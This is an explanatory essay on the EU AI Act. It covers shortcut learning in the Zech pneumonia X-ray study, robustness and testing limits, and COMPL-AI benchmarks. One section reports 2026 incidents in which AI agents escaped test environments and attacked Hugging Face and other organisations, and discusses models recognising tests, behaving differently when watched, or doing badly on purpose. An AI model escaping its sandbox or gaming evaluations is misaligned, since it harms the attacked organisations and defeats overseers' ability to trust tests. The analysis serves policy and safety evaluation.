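In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The models used an earlier design that had done well on the NIH images.

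The researchers measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Trained on | New images from the same source | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
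| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five drops were too large to put down to chance. The other two were for the single-source models in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The result in the last row looks worse when measured by false alarms. With a cut-off that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model trained on both sources wrongly flagged 29% of the pneumonia-free images from those sources and 77% of those from Indiana. The researchers also reset the cut-off for each test, which a hospital can do only if it already knows which of its patients have pneumonia.

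### A model that recognises the hospital

The AUC of 0.931 is suspiciously high, because the same model got only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient for pneumonia risk gets an AUC of 0.861.

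To use this rule, a model has to identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate model to do this, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But the token wasn't necessary, since most small regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source.

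A model could even tell, without error, whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so even a model trained only at this hospital could have used differences between the scanners to predict pneumonia.

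To test whether such shortcuts caused the drop, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients. In each, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641, respectively. A company that chose between these two models by the usual test, on new images from the training hospitals, would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

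A weakness of the study is that pneumonia was labelled more loosely at Mount Sinai than elsewhere. An X-ray there counted as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, so some of the drops in the first table may come from the labels. Labelling differences can't easily explain the results for the five datasets, because they all used the same labelling rules.

The models are also old and, at seven million fitted numbers, small. Developers can now train on images from many more hospitals, so the drops in performance measured in 2018 are a poor guide to the size of the drops in current products. But newer models can also learn to rely on the scanner, because doing so lowers the training penalty if the scanner predicts the disease in the training data. Products in use have had similar problems. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported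 that a widely used sepsis warning model did much worse on their patients than its developer, Epic, had stated.

### Medical devices after the 2026 amendment

An X-ray model that detects disease is a medical device, so the Act covers it through Annex I. According to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI medical devices need an outside check under the EU's device rules, which automatically makes them high-risk. Unlike the maker of a loan model, the maker of an X-ray model therefore can't normally assess its own product.

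During the negotiations over the 2026 amendment, Parliament proposed moving the AI requirements for medical devices into the sector's own law, as the final text does for machinery. The industry wanted this too. MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had got an exemption after pressure from Germany but medical devices had not.

Devices will therefore have to meet the AI Act as well as the device rules from 2 August 2028. However, the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements where the law specific to a product protects people equally well. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework and give the AI Act only a limited role, so the arrangement could change again before 2028.

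### "Appropriate", "as resilient as possible" and "acceptable"

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. A later paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A new scanner would probably count as such an inconsistency.

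*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that these are two different standards. An "appropriate" level allows a compromise, but "as resilient as possible" seems not to. Training a model to withstand disturbed images can make it less accurate on clean ones, so if a company made its X-ray model as resilient as possible, the model might miss more pneumonia in ordinary use.

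Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". It is unclear, for example, whether a model with an AUC of 0.80 at one hospital and 0.72 at another performs consistently. They use Article 9 to help interpret the requirement, since the appropriate level presumably depends on how much risk may remain.

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, be "judged to be acceptable". To meet this requirement under the European Commission's edition, the provider first removes or reduces risks through the design "in as far as technically feasible", then adds safeguards against what is left, and finally informs the users and trains them where appropriate.

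Read literally, "technically feasible" sets no limit on cost, and it is always feasible to collect images from another fifty hospitals. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* relates the Act to an older principle from safety regulation, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company can stop when reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Most engineers would probably read Article 9 this way anyway, but someone still has to decide how much preventing a missed case of pneumonia is worth.

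### Robust in what respect, and against what

By 2025, the European standards bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no X-ray model can do. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word is meaningful only once a provider has specified what must stay stable (robustness of what) and under which changes (robustness to what). Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

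It is hard to choose which measures of performance must stay stable across hospitals. Suppose a model finds 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients at every hospital. At Mount Sinai, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, 82% of its positive results would be correct. In Indiana, where 1% of the images did, only 8% would be. The same model would be perfectly robust by the first two measures, but its positive results would be much less reliable in Indiana.

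For the X-ray model, the framework could lead to a plan like this:

| Change | How to test it | What must stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Use images from every make of scanner in the hospitals that will buy the model | The share of pneumonia cases found, with the cut-off left alone |
| Patient mix | Report results separately for wards, emergency patients and outpatients, and by age | The same share, and the meaning of the score (about 20% of patients with a score of 20% have pneumonia) |
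| Image noise | Add noise, blur or compression, or cover the metal token | The score for that image |
| Deliberate manipulation | Calculate small pixel changes that are meant to fool the model | The decision for that image |

The last row falls under a separate paragraph of Article 15, which covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's behaviour. How much effort this deserves depends on whether anyone could gain from a false result. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published medical studies that tested for different problems. One tested a kidney cancer model against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis model on X-rays from Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured how much the AUC changed, and both could call the result "robustness", but a good result on one test is not evidence of a good result on the other.

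Neither the plan nor the framework sets pass marks. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to set principles and vocabulary, and a standard for each field to list the changes that matter there, with suitable tests. The standards bodies would also keep a public collection of good methods that providers could add to, so that the guidance didn't go out of date between editions. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission itself requested a range of technical options for providers to choose from, which the planned general standards don't yet offer.

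A specific standard seems right for medical imaging. For chest X-rays, it could require tests at several outside hospitals and on every common make of scanner, and an inspector could check that in an afternoon. But JTC 21 is already late with the general standards, and nine or ten more sets would take it years. A long list of options also lets a provider choose the test that its model passes. And a list can include only the changes that someone has thought of. Before 2018, for example, few people would have listed images stored with black and white reversed.

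### What 3,000 tests without a failure can prove

Suppose a company tests its model on 3,000 cases and it gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one for which the chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the model has no failures in 3,000 cases, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

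This is a strong result, and it needs no knowledge of how the model works. However, several conditions have to hold:

- The cases must be independent. The 112,120 NIH images came from only 30,805 patients, and ten X-rays of the same person are worth much less than X-rays of ten people.
- They must include enough of the cases that matter. If a model caught all 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, it could still be missing 7% of them in the long run. Testing it on 3,000 pneumonia cases there would take about 300,000 X-rays.
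- The right answers must be right. If radiologists' reports are wrong about 2% of patients, nobody can use them to show a failure rate of 0.1%.
- The cases must come from the same source as the future ones.

The last condition failed in Zech's experiment, and more data of the same kind doesn't help with it. Say the model fails on 0.1% of ordinary images, and the hospital then buys a new scanner that takes 5% of its X-rays. If the model fails on 20% of those, its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the limit the company had correctly calculated.

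A test at an outside hospital is better evidence, but it covers only one hospital, and some shortcuts work everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors have already inserted to treat it. A model that relies on the tube could pass tests at hospitals all over the world and still miss the patients who need help most, because they don't have a tube yet.

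### Proofs about small changes

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model's answer stays the same for every input in a given range. For example, the loan model approved a woman with a score of −2, which is below the cut-off of about −1.73. Suppose the bank's figure for her repayments could be wrong by up to two percentage points, and its figure for her time at her address by up to half a year. Her score can then change by at most 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, so it lies between −2.15 and −1.85, and she gets the loan for every combination of figures in those ranges. Testing could not check every combination, because there are infinitely many.

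For an image model, the range might be every version of an X-ray in which no pixel changes by more than one shade of grey out of 256. A verifier works through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest value each unit can take. The simplest method assumes that all units could take their worst values at once. This can't really happen, so the calculated limits are wider than the real ones, and after many layers they may be too wide to prove anything, even if the model is stable.

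Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. In the most common type of network, a unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If the range allows both, the verifier may have to check each, so 30 undecided units can mean over a billion cases. Exact proofs have therefore worked best on small networks and for tiny changes, which leave few units undecided, whereas a network like Zech's calculates millions of values for each image. Looser methods can handle larger networks, but they fail to prove many things that are true. Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the model's most common answer. It works for large models, but the guarantee covers only this combined answer and is itself statistical.

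Verification is useful for the "image noise" and "deliberate manipulation" rows of the table, as long as the changes are small. It helps little with a change of scanner, because a different make changes almost every pixel, often by a lot, and nobody has a formula for "all X-rays that this scanner could produce". Verification also proves only that a model's answers are stable, not that they are accurate. A model that recognises the hospital could pass by giving the same wrong answer for every slightly altered version of an image.

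### Watching the model after the sale

A company can't test its model on scanners that don't exist yet, so much depends on the monitoring that Article 72 requires after sale, for as long as the system is in use. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could fit their plans to their own organisations.

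Providers can monitor the inputs or the results. Monitoring inputs is quick and needs no diagnoses. A program that can tell hospitals apart almost perfectly can also raise an alarm when images arrive from an unfamiliar scanner. The system could then withhold its prediction and send the images to a radiologist, which would be one of the "fail-safe plans" that Article 15 mentions. But many of these alarms would be false. A model could identify 96% of the Indiana images as coming from Indiana, yet the two single-source pneumonia models did not do detectably worse there.

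Monitoring a model's results shows whether it still works, but takes longer. Suppose a hospital has 30 pneumonia cases a month and a model that normally finds 95% of them, missing one or two. After a software update on the scanner, the model finds only 85%. If the hospital investigates whenever there are four or more misses in a month, it has about a two-thirds chance of noticing the drop in the first month, and a false alarm roughly every 16 months when the model is working normally. These rates are tolerable, but they hold only if someone finds the missed cases. If doctors send patients home because the model found no pneumonia, some of the misses will never appear in the count.

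Buscemi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into a list of checks. The list includes stress tests, detecting changes in the data, and deliberately causing faults to see whether the system recovers. They class all of these as tests of the system, but as worded, the checks mostly have the assessor confirm that the provider has run such tests or has a mechanism in place, not that the model stayed above some level of accuracy.

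### When an update makes a new product

If monitoring shows that the model does badly on a new scanner, the obvious remedy is to retrain it with images from that scanner. Under the Act, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance are not substantial modifications.

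A provider could therefore write into its first assessment that it will retrain the model every year on images from new customers, and release the new version only if that version finds at least as many pneumonia cases as the old one at each of ten hospitals. An assessor can judge this plan before anyone has seen the new images. Without a plan, someone has to decide whether each update "affects compliance", which is hard to tell from the change itself because retraining slightly alters millions of numbers in the model. Accuracy usually barely changes, but the provider knows this only after testing the new version again.

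Retraining can also create a feedback loop, as it could have in Amsterdam. Radiologists who see the model's output may write reports that agree with it, and the company may then use those reports as training labels. Article 15 in the European Commission's edition requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce this risk as far as possible. Having some radiologists read a sample of images without seeing the model's output would help, and would also reveal missed cases.

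The exemption for models already on sale ends when their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason not to update them. A company that redesigns its model to make it safer at new hospitals has to comply with the whole Act, while a competitor that leaves its old model unchanged does not. The device rules still apply to both, which limits the harm.

### Medicines are approved on statistics too

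Someone could reasonably object that this holds AI to too high a standard. Regulators approve medicines based on trials with a few thousand patients, often without fully understanding how the drug works. Rare side effects are discovered only after the drug is on sale, yet nobody concludes from this that "safe" has no meaning for medicines.

Testing has mostly the same strengths and limits for X-ray models as for drugs. The calculation with 3,000 cases is the same, and both need monitoring afterwards. The comparison also suggests a sensible way to limit claims. A regulator approves a drug for certain patients at a certain dose, and it could approve an X-ray model for adult inpatients imaged on four named makes of scanner.

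The comparison with medicines is weaker when conditions change. A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, and although patients differ, their biology doesn't change when a hospital replaces its equipment. The X-ray model's input can change, because it comes from that equipment. Drug trials also usually compare patients who got the drug with similar patients who didn't, and measure whether they recovered. Zech's models, like many others, were tested on whether they matched what radiologists had written, which a model can do without helping any patient. Regulators decide whether a medicine's benefit justifies its risk, whereas under the draft standard on risk management the provider of an AI system sets its own criteria, even if an outside body later checks its work.

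A closer comparison might be a laboratory instrument, which staff check on their own samples before relying on it. A hospital could similarly test an X-ray model on 3,000 of its own old images in a day. If the hospital is like those in Indiana, about 30 of the images will show pneumonia. With so few cases, the test would reveal a severe failure but could easily miss a drop in performance from 95% to 90%.

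## Safety: the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents

The Act's rules for X-ray models won't apply until 2028, but providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to follow safety rules since August 2025. The Commission may soon open formal investigations under those safety rules into agents that escaped while two companies were testing them.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had left their test environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion a week earlier, knowing that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model it ran on. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached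 the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In early September, MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website in a separate incident.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the attacks on Hugging Face and the three organisations were unplanned. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that both companies were among more than 30 that had received requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

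According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked the companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Nobody has yet ruled that either company broke the Act.

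### The provider defines acceptable risk

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "adequate" cybersecurity

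The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. The provider writes a framework for managing risk and identifies the systemic risks of each model. It must always consider four risks, which Fortune (2026) lists from a Commission statement: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider then tests the model, estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead.

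artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) covers the step that matters most here, risk acceptance. The provider defines "tiers" of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and decides which tiers it will accept. It has to justify them and leave a safety margin, but the Code sets neither the tiers nor the size of the margin.

Each provider sets the pass mark for its own model, as under the draft standard on risk management. One provider might forbid release if its model succeeds at more than 30 of 100 simulated attempts to break out of a test environment, and another might set the limit at 60.

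The Code does set numbers where they are easier to agree on, such as the five days a signatory has to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), reports must include the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause.

There are reasons to let providers define the tiers. The Code's preamble describes finding the most effective safety methods as an evolving challenge, so a fixed limit could soon be out of date. Providers also know their models best. No one has an accepted way to calculate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so a limit such as "one in a million per year" would look precise but could not be checked. And because the Code is voluntary, fewer providers might have signed it if the limits were strict.

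The Commission can still decide that a signatory's tiers are too lax, because following the Code brings no presumption of conformity.

To do that, it needs people who can examine the evidence. The enforcing unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to The Next Web. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, similarly complained that almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack came from the company responsible.

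### A whole study on one commitment

Even the organisational parts of the Code need a lot of interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a provider to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, the Commission published a study on how to interpret just this commitment, one of ten in the chapter.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on the first part, which it finds most in need of clarification. Providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The study examines the ordinary meaning of the rule's words, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose. It then compares the result with practice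 in other safety-critical industries and produces a detailed checklist.

An inspector could use such a checklist to check whether a company has filled each role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes similar criteria, such as an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee for risk. But a company could fill every role and still accept too much risk. A "healthy" culture is harder to check, because a company can document its safety training without showing that it would listen to an employee who wanted to stop a launch.

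### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The Commission's case depends partly on whether the Act applies, which is a separate question from measurement. *Article 2*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because it happened in pre-market testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this view, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The exception for real-world testing may not bring the attack under the rules. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory,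 and an agent that escapes from a laboratory is not part of a planned trial.

The other reading has several arguments in its favour:

- One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as DIGITAL SME notes. An exemption for testing before release can't easily cover a released model.
- Article 55 lists "development" among the sources of systemic risk. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".
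- Providers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. At least one duty can therefore begin before release.
- Internal use may itself count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

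Not all of these arguments apply to an unreleased model. The Act can require a provider to evaluate a model before selling it without making the provider liable for every experiment on a model it never sells. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has analysed the Act's scope and concludes that work before any internal or external deployment falls outside the Act, though it sees some uncertainty about internal deployment of general-purpose models.

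Whether the exemption applies may therefore depend on where testing ends and internal use begins. Suppose a company tests a new model in the morning, and its engineers use it to write code for the company's products in the afternoon. If the afternoon's use places the model on the market, the exemption no longer covers the next morning's tests. The Commission told MLex that internal use such as the two companies' testing "might" count as market placement and that it would assess each incident separately.

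Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, argued that an experimental agent can't enter a "regulatory black hole" by leaving its test environment.

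The second reading seems stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the first is stronger for a model used only in tests. There is also a practical reason to keep some exemption, because companies discover dangerous abilities by testing for them and might test less if each experiment carried heavy duties. But an attack does the victim the same harm whether or not the model has been released.

### Why safety tests of these models are weak evidence

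Even if the Act applies, the Commission will struggle to decide whether a provider tested a model well enough. An X-ray company can list the scanners and patients its model should work on. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and a customer can connect it to email, a bank account or a power company's software. Testing it on 10,000 programming tasks reveals little about how it would handle payments.

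Some abilities also become apparent only after release. According to a recital quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market or deployers interact with it. Users can get the same model to complete tasks it failed in the developer's tests by finding better instructions, giving it new tools or letting it work for longer.

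The third difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic described this problem in February 2026 in its system card (a public report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research had found no clear case of serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

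Anthropic had reported that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. The model may have recognised more tests than that, since it can recognise one without saying so. Anthropic also suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests and found that misbehaviour sometimes increased. This is better evidence than the remarks alone because it suggests that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour.

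Test results can be much weaker evidence of an agent's behaviour in real use if the agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without once leaving its permitted area. By the calculation used for the X-ray model, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if it recognised 800 of the tasks as tests and would always behave well in those, only the other 200 are evidence of its behaviour in real use, and they support a limit of about 1.5%. If it recognised all 1,000, the result would be no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

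In practice, the tester doesn't know which 200 tasks to count. More realistic tests help, but they require giving the agent something like real websites and tools. The 2026 incidents show the risk of doing this when the test environment isn't properly closed. A model that thinks it is being tested could also behave worse, if it treats a real organisation as part of the exercise. So bad behaviour in a test is also an imperfect guide to real use.

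The Code tries to deal with this by requiring evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests. It sets no limit on how often a model may recognise that it's being tested, and it's hard to see how it could while researchers still rely largely on the model's own remarks to measure this.

Monitoring after release can compensate for some of this. But Küsters warns that detecting a problem in one agent's written reasoning is very different from raising useful alarms across millions of runs. If a company has a million runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have 1,000 false alarms a day to check. They may miss a real problem even if the monitor flagged it.

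### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The European Commission's *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out the main powers beyond requests for information:

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Evaluate a model, with outside experts and access to source code if needed | The provider's information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks |
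| Request measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules, or failed to comply with a request, intentionally or negligently |

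Article 93 lets the Commission request that a model be restricted or withdrawn from the European market, so the technology lawyer Barry Scannell was too pessimistic when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models there. He also said that the office's strongest power is a fine, and he is right that a fine is the main sanction for ignoring such a request and that a model might remain available on the internet anyway.

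Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but doesn't mention Article 55. To demand better safety measures under Article 93, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. It could still fine a provider for breaking Article 55 without taking these steps.

The companies' duties under Article 55 began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches had come to light. The companies might also argue that the Commission can't punish conduct before that date. It could more easily pursue a failure to correct the problem afterwards, or an incomplete answer to its questions.

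A first decision could settle whether the exemption covers an agent that escapes before release, and whether the required risk assessment must include the provider's own test environment. It could also show whether a company can defend itself by proving it followed its own framework. If the Commission found that a company had kept to its tiers but set them too high, it would have to explain what a reasonable limit was, which other providers could compare with their own. Christoph Winter, who edited a legal commentary on these rules, writes in a post by the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most important ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". A company could challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

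The case may end without such answers. If, during talks with the AI Office, a company offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. OpenAI or Anthropic could, for example, promise to isolate test environments more strictly and have outsiders check them. This might make testing safer sooner than years of litigation would, but other providers would still not know how much risk Article 55 allows.

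## All four goals at once: COMPL-AI and the limits of outside testing

An investigator needs tests that match the Act's requirements to judge whether a language model meets them. In October 2024, ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released a free set of such tests called COMPL-AI. INSAIT (2024) described it as the first framework for evaluating generative AI under the Act. It touches on all four goals and combines the duties for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models, because a language model can fall under both.

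### From a principle to a score

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, got from the Act to a score in four steps:

1. They took six ethical principles from one of the Act's recitals, such as transparency.
2. They looked for articles that bear on each principle and turned them into technical requirements, using terms that AI researchers already work with.
3. They chose benchmarks for each requirement. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.
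4. They put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. They averaged the results for each requirement, then for each principle, and finally for the whole model.

The researchers split the principle that covers non-discrimination into two requirements: bias, which is about how a model portrays groups, and fairness, which is about whether it treats people differently in a concrete task. They chose two benchmarks for fairness.

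In the first, the model reads ten or more facts about a person and guesses whether that person earns more than a certain amount. The researchers calculate the gap between men and women in selection rates, here the share that the model puts above the limit. They also calculate the gaps in true and false positive rates and keep the larger one. The score is

1 − (selection gap + error gap) / 2

Suppose the model predicts that 30% of men and 20% of women earn more than the limit. It correctly identifies 80% of the men who do but only 66% of the women, and the gap in false positives is smaller. Its score is 1 − (0.10 + 0.14) / 2, or 0.88.

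In the second benchmark, the model recommends 20 films to a user. The researchers then ask again with a personal detail added, such as the user's religion, and compare the two lists. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number of distinct films across the two, so ten shared films give 10/30, or 0.33. They repeat this for eight kinds of detail and count only the worst-scoring group for each.

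Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 1.00 on the first benchmark and 0.02 on the second, for an average of 0.51 on fairness. Averaging that with its 0.77 for bias gave 0.64 for the principle, and averaging that with its scores for the other principles gave 0.72 overall.

The 0.51 is hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the income test earn more than the limit. A model that got everyone right would score 0.90, because its selection rates differ by 20 points, but a model that answered "no" for everyone would score a perfect 1.00. The researchers left accuracy out of this score because other benchmarks cover it. In the film test, 0.02 corresponds to less than one shared film, but a model that gives a different list every time would score just as badly, even if it ignored the user's religion. It is also doubtful that different film recommendations put a user at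 a disadvantage.

### What the twelve models scored

Guldimann and colleagues derived 18 requirements and ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models. The benchmarks covered 12 of the requirements. For four others, such as environmental impact, they used forms for the provider to fill in or summaries of other results. They found no adequate test for the last two, explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome). They derived no requirements from the principle of human oversight, which they think concerns the whole system rather than the model.

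These are the results that bear on the four goals:

| Goal | Requirement | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Robustness and predictability | 0.53 to 0.90 |
| Safety | Resistance to cyberattacks | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| Safety | Avoiding harmful content | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Safety | Corrigibility | No test |
| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations | 0.48 to 0.91 |
| Transparency | Interpretability | 0.61 to 0.98 |
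| Transparency | Disclosing that it is an AI | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Transparency | Explainability | No test |
| Traceability | Traceability | 0 for every model |
| Non-discrimination | Bias | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Non-discrimination | Fairness | 0.37 to 0.63 |

Every model also got a perfect score for protecting private data. In that test, the researchers gave the model a person's name and checked whether it completed a sentence with that person's email address. Without the models' training data, they could only guess which addresses a model might have memorised, and they considered the test largely ineffective. They couldn't run their tests of training data at all.

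GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, but it and the other models tested are now several generations old. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have also been rebuilding the tests. Their software page, *COMPL-AI*, lists 27 benchmarks, nine of them for capabilities such as coding and mathematics. It still includes both fairness benchmarks but has none for traceability, privacy, copyright or training data. The developers plan to add the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, and they post their latest results on a public leaderboard.

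### Whether a score shows compliance

A provider that wants to use a benchmark score as evidence of compliance first has to show that the benchmark measures what the law requires. COMPL-AI's traceability benchmark doesn't measure whether a system keeps logs, as Article 12 requires. It checks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise a model's text. Article 50 does require AI-made content to be marked, but the insurance agent could watermark every letter and still keep no logs.

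The interpretability benchmarks have a similar problem. They measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A loan officer would find this useful, but it wouldn't help her interpret a particular refusal, which is what Article 13 is about.

The result also has to remain valid when the test changes. The first version of COMPL-AI often took the multiple-choice option to which the model assigned the highest probability. In the new version, the model writes out its answer. The makers warn against comparing scores from the two versions, even for the same benchmark. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 0.70, the same model might pass in one version and fail in the other.

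Results can differ even more between tests of the same requirement. Mistral-7B kept 98% of its accuracy on a knowledge test when the questions contained spelling mistakes, slang and other changes that left the meaning intact. But when the researchers edited film reviews to reverse their verdict, it identified the new verdict only 12% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its robustness score of 0.53 averages these and three other results. In the hiring experiments, adding an employer's description of itself was enough to produce large gaps between groups. A model that detects a test may also behave differently in use.

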